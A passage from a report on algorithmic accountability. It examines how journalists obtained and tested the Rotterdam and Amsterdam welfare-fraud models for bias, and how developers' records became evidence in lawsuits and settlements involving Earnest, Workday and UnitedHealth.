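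The legal scholar Ashley Deeks proposed in 2019 that judges develop standards for explaining algorithms case by case, as they have developed much of the common law. A judge can ask what the people in a particular dispute need to know about the system, while a legislature would have to write one rule for very different uses. Deeks also expected judges' demands to encourage developers to build systems they could explain.

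In the Idaho rulings, the court asked what someone would need to challenge a cut. It applied this question first to the notices, then to the assessment booklet, and later to the manual of a different tool. The question is a better guide than a general demand for transparency because it separates pages that a participant could use from those that only a competitor would want.

But judges work slowly, and most have no training in statistics. Bradley wrote that the Wisconsin court was in no position to evaluate the research on COMPAS. Winmill remarked in 2025, after more than 13 years on the case, that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements meant to reform whole departments. Settlements can also end a case before appeal, as in Houston, where no appeals court reviewed Smith's reasoning. And judges generally rule only on the claims that people bring. Loomis did not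 make an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court never decided whether that guarantee allows a risk score to rate a defendant as riskier because he is a man.

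## Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam: full access to the model

Journalists obtained the machine-learning model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to look for welfare fraud. It was too complex for anyone to follow by hand, unlike the formulas in the American due-process cases. Amsterdam later let the journalists test a model designed to be readable.

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model to rank them by the risk that they were breaking the rules, and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores each year. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits, in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. People could lose some or all of their benefits over small errors.

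### How journalists obtained the Rotterdam model

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, spent nearly two years sending freedom of information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to share its code. It also released the list of inputs, its evaluations of the model and its handbook for data scientists. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED magazine, the city handed over the trained model when it faced possible court action.

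The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with a chart of each input. In the page's source code, the journalists found the records behind the charts. These covered 12,707 people whom the city had previously investigated, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam confirmed that it had disclosed the records by accident and asked the journalists to delete them. The journalists kept them for their analysis, planning to delete them after publication, because they had no other data on real people with which to test the model.

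The model was a gradient boosting machine with 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, each containing up to nine questions. Training builds the trees one after another, each one to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. To score a person, the model adds up the values from all 500 trees and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

This model is close in size to the invented lender's ensemble at the start of this report, and checking one score by hand could mean answering 4,500 questions. The same fact can also have opposite effects on different people. If a question about gender comes early in a tree, the later questions may differ for men and women, so being male may raise one person's score and lower another's.

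### What the files revealed before anyone ran the model

The journalists could learn a good deal just from reading the code, the list of inputs and the data:

- Caseworkers' subjective assessments supplied 54 of the 315 inputs, and some of these concerned people's appearance.
- Where caseworkers could write a general comment, the model used only whether they had written one. "Shows no desire to achieve results" therefore counted the same as praise.
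- One input was a numerical code for the person's language. Half the people had the code 0, and the city did not know what it meant.
- Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, although a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet the city's own evaluation ranked age as by far the most important input.
- The data put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud in the same category.

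A court or a councillor could understand these faults without any statistics, and some may also matter legally. About 20 inputs concerned language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent advisory body, has found that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin. If a court agreed, the list of inputs would be strong evidence by itself.

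The files also let outsiders check what the city told the public. In *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city states that the model did not process age, nationality or health status. The statement about age cannot be right for the version the journalists examined, which the city used in 2020 and 2021. The entry may describe a different version, since Rotterdam retrained the model every year and changed the inputs several times.

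But the list of inputs does not show whether each one raises or lowers the score, or by how much. Even the ranking by importance shows only that the model relied heavily on age, not whether it gave higher scores to younger or older people.

### Changing one trait at a time

To find out, the journalists ran two kinds of test. Like the city, they counted the top 10% of scores as high risk. In the first test they scored the real people in the training data and compared groups. The model treats men and women equally by this standard if

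P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man)

In the second test, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Everything else about each person stayed the same, so only gender could account for a difference in scores. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same idea when they gave language models pairs of loan applications.

Some inputs had to change together. A person with two children must also count as a parent, for instance, and the journalists found more than 130 such dependencies. Their main results were:

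| Trait | Comparing real groups | Changing only this trait |
|---|---|---|
| Had not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high risk as people who had | More than 1.5 times as likely as if they had passed 720 days earlier |
| Parent | Slightly more than twice as likely as non-parents | With one child, 1.09 times the expected 10% |
| Woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
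| Young | Higher scores at younger ages | Average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559 depending on age |

The results for parents and women show why both tests are necessary. Parents scored much higher as a group, but mostly because of other traits that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship. The comparison of real groups understated the model's penalty for being a woman, because women had other traits that partly offset it.

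The tests also help answer different legal questions. Changing one trait shows whether the trait itself raises a person's risk score. Comparing real groups comes closer to providing the evidence someone would need to claim indirect discrimination.

Changing several traits together had much larger effects. When the journalists set all the language inputs to poor Dutch for everyone, people were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high risk as when everyone had good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man.

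The journalists also estimated how far such changes would move one person up the city's list. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, counting from the lowest risk, and those above 27,000 were likely to face investigation. Changing his sex to female added 4,542 places, having two children added 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. Together, these changes describe a single mother ranked at about 28,700, well above the 27,000 mark.

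These places are approximate because the journalists had to simulate the other 30,000 scores from an average and a measure of spread. The order in which they changed the traits does not affect the final place, but it probably affects the share attributed to each trait. Shapley values avoid this dependence by averaging over every order.

### What the Rotterdam tests could not determine

Rotterdam did not disclose which people in the training data had broken the rules, so the journalists could measure whom the model flagged but not whom it flagged wrongly. If parents did break the rules more often, a higher score for parents might be accurate, though the city would still have to justify using it.

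Even the missing records might not have settled this. The city had chosen some people for investigation at random and others through anonymous tips or checks on particular groups. If tips uncover violations more often than the other methods, and women are more often the subject of tips, a model trained on the results will associate women with fraud even if they commit no more of it than men.

The city's evaluations reported that the model was 50% better at finding violations than random selection, a figure the journalists could not have worked out from the model itself. Random checks found violations among about 21% of recipients. If the evaluation measured the success rate of investigations, the model would have found about 315 violations in 1,000 investigations, compared with 210 from random selection, and about 685 people would have been investigated with no violation found.

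Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a graph of the model's performance for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". This seems slightly too harsh given the city's figure, but the improvement over guessing is small for a system that used 315 facts about each person.

### Amsterdam's readable alternative

Amsterdam wanted to avoid this kind of model. In a recent scandal over childcare benefits, Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, many of them migrants or migrants' children, of fraud. The national government resigned over it in 2021.

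Amsterdam had begun designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The model would screen new welfare applications and send suspicious ones to an investigator. Caseworkers had previously chosen which applications to investigate, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

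Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that Amsterdam chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque ones. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city wanted its staff to see which data had led to a flag. The city used an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of additive model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia patients.

Like Rotterdam's model, an explainable boosting machine consists of many small trees that correct one another's errors, but each tree normally uses only one input. All the trees that use assets, for example, therefore add up to a single curve, like the pneumonia model's curve for age. Rotterdam's trees do not combine into such curves, because one tree could use up to nine inputs.

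Smart Check had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets, income, housing and the number of addresses on file. It flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56. This threshold corresponds to a total of about 0.24, converted to a probability with the formula used for the pneumonia model. Suppose the baseline is −0.2, and an applicant gets +0.3 for earlier benefits, −0.1 for assets, +0.4 for having four addresses on file and nothing for the other inputs. The total is 0.4 and the risk is 0.60, so the model flags the application. Without the points for addresses, the total would be 0 and the risk 0.50, below the threshold.

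A caseworker can see from this that the addresses made the difference, and the applicant can check whether the record is correct. But the curve does not show why someone with four addresses would be more likely to submit a faulty application.

The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely stand-ins such as postcodes. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) had warned that AI systems often become biased by using sensitive information such as age or gender. Because the model does not use nationality, none of the 15 curves can show how it treats people of different nationalities, so the city had to compare the results for each group to find out.

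### Four measures of bias

Before the pilot, Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Its experts then re-examined the flagged applications to see which ones deserved investigation, without any consequences for the applicants. In a separate account of its work in Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model on four measures:

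| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations equally between groups.

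A model can meet that reasonable aim and still treat innocent people unequally. These figures imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with about 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the city's measure would show no bias. But a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

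By the city's measure, the original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's data scientists corrected the nationality disparity by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among applications that had deserved investigation, and did the opposite among those that had not. This weakened the link in the training data between faulty applications and traits common among non-Western applicants.

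The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and outsiders found it because they chose their own groups to test.

The journalists could do this without seeing any individual's records. They designed the tests, and the city ran them on its data and sent back totals for eight groups. This gave them the information about mistakes that Rotterdam had withheld, but they had to trust the city's calculations. They saw no sign of manipulation, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports suggests that other public bodies could offer the same kind of access. This seems a good way to allow testing while protecting privacy,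 as long as someone can verify the totals.

### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

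Investigations probably increased because the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city had already tested the corrected model and found it fair, so the change probably came from something the model's curves would not show: the new applicants, how staff judged their applications, or chance, since some groups must have been fairly small.

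The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account on its research website. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers. If so, the city could only have compared the model with caseworkers' decisions about other applicants, which would be weaker evidence that the model worked better.

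In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The register entry, last updated in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer to most groups.

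### Whether such a model should exist

Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their representatives, opposed the model from the start. In late 2021, the team explained the model's inputs and bias tests to the council. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and argued that this did not justify processing everyone's personal data in this way. It also objected to treating age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

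The city removed age and some other inputs in response, but continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved because there was "too much emotion" in the group. His comment does not answer the council's argument about proportionality. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, complained that politicians heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

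Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the problems were impossible to fix. Reweighting might make the model fair to migrants on average but not to migrant women, or to migrant women in a particular district, and the city could not test every combination. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown it was necessary. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

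The worry about combinations has some support from Rotterdam, where a few traits together had a much larger effect than any one of them alone. But the same worry applies to any way of selecting people, including caseworkers' judgement. The argument about necessity is stronger, because the city had justified the model by promising fewer and better investigations.

Making the model readable helped this debate. The Participation Council knew that age was an input, so it could object, and the city could remove it. But the council mainly objected to scoring welfare applicants at all, and showing it the model's curves could not have resolved that objection.

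### The comparison with caseworkers

Some of the model's defenders think the city judged it by the wrong standard. Before the pilot, Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers for bias and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that dropping the model meant returning to the caseworkers' process. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than humans.

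A city that rejects a model because of a 22% gap should want to know whether its caseworkers' gap is larger. Amsterdam found the model easier to correct than its staff. It could change the model's weights and run the test again, whereas according to Chen nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

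The comparison with caseworkers still does not justify using Smart Check. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, just as the caseworkers had, and by Lighthouse Reports' account it was hardly any better at finding errors. Adopting it would have replaced one biased process with another at considerable cost. The test also relied on human experts to decide which flags were wrong, which the city admitted was subjective. The test could therefore have missed biases that the experts and caseworkers shared.

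A better result would not have satisfied the Participation Council either. Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, agreed that the existing system discriminated and said the council had always thought so. The comparison can show which process does less harm, but not whether the city should investigate so many applicants.

### Legal and political consequences

Both cities stopped their models without a court ordering them to. Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021, before the journalists obtained it. Earlier that year, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had criticised the model in *gekleurde technologie*. The report found that people could not properly see what part the algorithm played in their selection, and that low literacy might stand in for other traits. Rotterdam later told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had also found bias it could not remove.

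The published investigation may have had more influence on the new version of the model that Rotterdam was developing. In July 2023 the national data protection authority was reported to have "great concerns". A councillor asked the city about them, and Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) answered that September. The city eventually abandoned the new version because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills would lead to discrimination.

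In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting fraud, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because it was not transparent enough (Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak, 2020, *SyRI-wetgeving in strijd met artikel 8 EVRM*). The court also found that the legislation failed to respect limits on how much data the government may use and for what purposes. Such a ruling does not require proof that the system discriminated.

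The journalists' results are useful evidence about the Rotterdam model, but they don't explain why it picked a particular person for investigation. The right to an explanation that CK won in Austria may not help that person either, because it covers only solely automated decisions, and both cities stressed that employees made the final decision about benefits. The person would have to argue that selection for an investigation is itself a decision, with effects serious enough for the right to apply.

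Access like this also remains hard to get. In November 2025, the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom (2025) reported that the ten largest Dutch municipalities, including Rotterdam and Amsterdam, told the public too little about their algorithms. It had filed freedom of information requests for their impact assessments, and eight of the ten missed the legal deadline for a decision.

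## Developers' records as evidence: Earnest, Workday and UnitedHealth

Journalists could rerun Rotterdam's model as often as they liked, but rerunning a model does not show why its developers built it as they did. Selbst and Barocas think legal scrutiny should extend to those reasons when a model's rules make no intuitive sense, because the people who chose its goal, data and inputs can still explain their choices.

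### The choices behind a model

For a credit model, the choices begin with the goal. A lender may want to minimize losses from defaults, maximize profit, or reach people other lenders overlook. The goal affects the target variable, the outcome the model learns to predict. A lender worried about losses might predict the chance of default, while one that wants profit might predict the profit from each applicant. The two models could rank the same people differently, since someone who often pays late may bring in a lot of fees without ever defaulting.

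Developers then choose which past loans to train on, which inputs to include, how to treat unusual cases and which learning method to use. They work under constraints such as the price of better data, a shortage of skilled staff and competition from cheaper lenders. Little of this is visible in the finished model, and an input that the team tested and dropped leaves no trace in it.

The lender also has to decide how to use the output. One lender might automatically refuse anyone with a predicted default risk above 50%, while a credit union might ask a loan officer to review everyone between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people in poor neighbourhoods who will accept higher interest rates than their risk warrants. Selbst and Barocas point out that anyone can condemn this practice without looking at the model.

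They describe two ways outsiders could see records of these choices. One is an impact statement, modelled on the environmental impact statements that American law has required since 1970. The developer would publish a draft, invite comments, and publish a final version. The statement would predict the effects of the option the developer chose and of those it rejected, including doing nothing. The developer would not have to publish the model itself, but many firms would still object to revealing their strategy.

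Other records are private, but a regulator or an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain them. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a company plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The company can keep the assessment private, although official guidance encourages it to publish a summary. If the assessment indicates a high risk, the company must consult the data protection authority. In an American lawsuit, the parties can obtain such records through discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath.

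### A lender that uses social media

Selbst and Barocas illustrate the value of such records with a lender whose model uses social media data. The data reliably predict default, though nobody knows why. Journalists discover that the model has a disparate impact on Black applicants, and some of those denied loans sue. The lender must show a business need for the model, and the applicants can still win if an equally effective alternative would have done less harm.

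The applicants' lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. The engineer can only answer that the data support a link. If the law required the link to be intuitive, the lender would lose. It might have won if the engineer had been willing to offer a story, such as that people befriend others who handle money as they do.

If the team kept records, the lawyer can ask why it used social media data in the first place. Suppose it had tested three models on 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, and set each pass mark so that the approved loans had the same expected default rate:

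| Inputs | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Extra cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit file | 300 | 600 | None |
| Credit file and social media | 420 | 600 | Almost none |
| Credit file and verified rent payments | 480 | 600 | $60 |

The figures in this example are invented, but Selbst and Barocas imagine records showing that the strange data reduced the disparate impact and that more intuitive data were too expensive. If a court banned the social media data and the lender went back to credit files, it would refuse 120 more Black applicants. Using verified rent payments would have let the lender approve another 60, at a cost of $120,000, or $2,000 per additional loan. A court can decide whether the lender should have paid that without knowing how friendships predict default. Selbst and Barocas accept that it is difficult to draw a line based on cost and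 that records like these would not automatically justify the model.

The records would also help the applicants propose a less discriminatory alternative, because the lender's own team has already tested one. Applicants would normally have to guess what the lender could have built.

A comparison like this covers only the models the team chose to test, so a lender could make social media look good by testing it only against worse options. The applicants' expert would need the underlying data to find out whether a fourth model would have beaten all three.

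### The same lawsuit after the change to Regulation B

Selbst and Barocas assumed the judge would accept a disparate impact claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the amended Regulation B, the applicants would instead have to prove that the lender deliberately used the social media data as a stand-in for race.

The records would then matter as evidence of what the engineers intended. The table would probably defeat the claim, since a team trying to exclude Black applicants would hardly have picked data that helped those applicants. The claim would probably still fail even if a memo showed that the team had dismissed rent records as too expensive, because knowing about a harm is different from intending it.

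The applicants could ask the court to reject the CFPB's reading of the act, or sue under another law. The National Consumer Law Center notes that the Fair Housing Act covers home equity and home improvement loans as well as ordinary mortgages. The federal housing department proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation in January 2026, but claims under the Fair Housing Act rest on the act itself. The applicants would need a state law for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. The centre names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and state courts do not have to follow the CFPB when they interpret them.

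### What Massachusetts alleged about Earnest

Massachusetts gained access to the private files of Earnest Operations, the student lender mentioned earlier, through an investigation. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement on 10 July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025), and its *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations and terms. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

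Until September 2017, Earnest's scorecard for refinancing student loans used the cohort default rate, a government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The state alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Unlike the social media data, the input would have passed a test based on intuition, because most people would expect borrowers from a college with many defaults to be riskier. The state based its objection on results for whole groups, and alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

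The state also objected to a later model for new student loans, which Earnest allegedly designed, at least in part, to replicate its earlier decisions about refinancing. Until 2018, staff making those decisions could override the scorecard. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them, and could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. In internal messages, they discussed individual colleagues' biases. A model that copies such decisions may learn whom the staff favoured instead of who repaid. An explanation of a refusal would not reveal this to the applicant, because it would list the inputs that counted but not what the model was trained to predict.

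According to the state, some of Earnest's adverse action notices gave the wrong reasons. Employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and versions of the menu lacked some educational inputs that the models scored, such as the cohort default rate and the college's rank. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest also had software that generated reasons automatically, but when it failed, an employee had to work out, without any insight into the model, why it had refused the applicant. An applicant could not have known that such a notice was false, but an investigator could find the missing reasons by comparing the menu with the list of inputs.

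### The records that Earnest must keep

The settlement requires Earnest to create much of the file that Selbst and Barocas have in mind:

- An inventory of its lending models, with the training method, data, parameters, dates of use and results of discrimination tests for each.
- A record of each application, with the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used the prediction, the decision, the price offered and, if the applicant took the loan, whether they repaid it.
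- Procedures that hold its staff accountable for documenting every decision they make when developing a new model.
- A method for checking the accuracy of each reason in every adverse action notice.

Earnest must test its models for discrimination every year and keep records of its lending decisions for at least four years. It may no longer use the cohort default rate or the college's rank. It also may not ask applicants for access to their social media accounts, which would rule out one way of building the model in the hypothetical.

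The records of individual applications are the most useful part, because an expert could run the model on the stored inputs and check whether it produces the stored prediction. But nobody can record whether the people Earnest refused would have repaid, so the data cannot directly show whether the refusals were mistakes.

Earnest had up to 330 days after the settlement took effect to review its compliance, correct any problems and report to the state. It must then report annually for another three years, and the state can ask for the raw data on Massachusetts customers. The state must keep Earnest's confidential information secret, so a refused applicant may never see the reports or the data. The duty to test is part of the settlement, so it does not depend on Regulation B. Apart from the federal claim, the state had alleged that using the cohort default rate was unfair under Massachusetts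 consumer protection law.

### Rejected applicants against Workday

Private plaintiffs cannot order an investigation, so they have to persuade a judge to make the other side disclose its records. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

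Mobley had not seen the model, but he did not need to at first, because an American plaintiff only has to allege facts that make the claim plausible before discovery can begin. The court found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make Workday their agent, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains. This finding relied heavily on how much the software did automatically. A rejection in the middle of the night is useful evidence of automation because it suggests that nobody had read the application.

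One applicant's rejection from 100 jobs is weak evidence of discrimination. If employers reject 97% of applicants, and each result is independent of the others, about one in 20 people who apply for 100 jobs will be rejected every time, whatever their age or race. The plaintiffs therefore need rejection rates for whole groups of applicants.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue the age claim together. Workday can ask it to reverse that decision after discovery, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. The court later included people screened with HiredScore, a set of tools from a company Workday had bought. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* reports that the court postponed deciding whether the scoring methods differ too much to be handled in one case.

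### What Workday has had to disclose

The plaintiffs' requests for evidence have had mixed results, in part because a right to see records does not help if the company never made them. The plaintiffs asked for the group membership of the people in the data that Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this answer in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), a ruling by the magistrate judge Laurel Beeler.

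In July 2025 the district judge, Rita Lin, ordered Workday to list the employers that had used its tools, and the plaintiffs received a customer list that October. By January 2026 they had not subpoenaed any of these employers. They also seemed to have left volumes of Workday's documents unread for months. Lin wrote in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The case could involve hundreds of millions of applicants, so few law firms would have the staff to handle it. Selbst and Barocas's remedy depends on the opposing party having the resources to read the documents it receives.

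The most important dispute was over the data from Workday's bias tests, which the plaintiffs wanted. On 29 May 2026, Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered the data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday had stated that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice and not for business purposes, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had advertised its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler ruled that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not give up the privilege.

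This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on private records, because bias tests are the best evidence of whether a company knew that its model harmed a group and which alternatives it tried. A company can waive the privilege to present good results, as the lender in the hypothetical would, and keep bad results secret. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that companies put their lawyers in charge of bias testing to preserve the privilege.

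Beeler's reasons also suggest that companies would find it harder to argue that their tests were only for legal advice if the law required them to test their models and report the results to a regulator. The discrimination tests that Earnest must now run would probably be easier to obtain than Workday's.

The plaintiffs also asked for data on people who had applied to Workday's customers, which they could use to calculate rejection rates themselves. Beeler denied the request because Workday has no legal right to demand the data from its customers. Some of the employers the plaintiffs had already subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution. When one company builds the model and others hold the applications, each can tell the plaintiffs to ask the other for the data.

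Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports it had filed with two federal agencies that enforce employment discrimination law. Workday hires with the same tools it sells, so the reports may show whether it knew of disparities. One of them, the EEO-1, breaks down a company's workforce by race and sex but not by age, so it will be little help with the age claim.

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in June 2026 the plaintiffs' claims under California law survived an attempt to dismiss them, and that in July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. By then, no court had decided whether the tools discriminate.

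### Who decided on care at UnitedHealth

The lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth is mainly about how the company used its model. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the public insurance for older people. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the program nH Predict to deny post-acute care, the care patients need after leaving hospital.

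Federal Medicare law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, but not the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If the nH Predict program made them instead, UnitedHealth broke that promise even if every prediction was accurate. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes decisions about coverage.

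The plaintiffs asked for a wide range of documents. A magistrate judge granted much of the request on 9 March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026):

| Subject | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, its design, approval and use, and the names of its developers | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
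| Money | The purchase of naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and any expected savings on them | UnitedHealth's general value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
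| Investigations | Government investigations into the use of AI for post-acute claims | Internal investigations into other algorithms |

Nearly everything the judge granted concerns the choices Selbst and Barocas list, and the judge refused the parts people usually mean by "opening the black box". This makes sense because the claim is about who made the decisions. If a doctor signed every refusal, but doctors who often disagreed with the program lost their bonuses, a lawyer would find evidence of the lost bonuses in the pay records, not in the source code. The plaintiffs would have a strong argument for seeing the data and rules as well if they were claiming that nH Predict made bad predictions, as the Idaho participants claimed about their budget tool.

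UnitedHealth wanted to exclude documents from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. The judge required some from as early as 2017, because the plaintiffs need to compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after the change. The order cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase does not show that the program was responsible, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth, a new company, at the same time. Training materials and staff incentives from both periods could help to separate the program's effect from the company's.

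UnitedHealth had until 29 April 2026 to hand over tens of thousands of documents, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until September to submit expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over documents about how UnitedHealth had set its premiums, and over a new defence based on regulators' role in approving them, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). By then, almost three years after the lawsuit began, the court had not yet decided whether to allow a class action.

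### Records for show and records that nobody makes

If a company expects an opponent to read its records, its engineers may describe every choice as careful and discuss their doubts only in person. Selbst considered this kind of behaviour in a later article, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Any law that requires assessments has to leave developers some discretion, because only they know enough to assess a complex system. Selbst expects companies to use that discretion to avoid liability and protect their profits.

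Selbst thinks the consequences depend on what an assessment is for. One goal is to make developers consider harms early, while a system is still easy to change. Selbst expects this to work only in organisations that feel an obligation to society, since the others will do the minimum. The other goal is to show lawmakers how and why companies build these systems, so that they can write better rules. Selbst argues that even reluctant companies would contribute to this.

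This reply is more convincing for lawmakers than for courts. A regulator with 200 half-hearted assessments could still learn which tests are common and which groups companies tend to ignore. A court has to judge one company, which may have left out the evidence the court needs.

However, an investigator can compare a company's official account with its other records. Earnest's written policy required its compliance officer to receive a certificate that each new lending criterion met its fair lending policy. The state alleged that the officer had never received one. The state also had internal staff messages, which people write less carefully than a policy. Stored inputs and predictions are even harder to write just for appearances, because an expert can recalculate the predictions from the inputs.

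A company can also avoid creating damaging records. Some lenders may have done this by cutting back on fair lending tests since Regulation B changed. A law that only gave people access to existing records would reward companies for not checking their models for problems.

The best answer is to require specific records, as the Earnest settlement does, so that a missing test is itself a violation. Courts could also hold a missing test against the company, much as Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume discrimination when an employer cannot explain its model. Selbst and Barocas add that standards may develop over time. Once developers know about a common flaw, ordinary care includes checking for it, and a court could find a company negligent for skipping the check.

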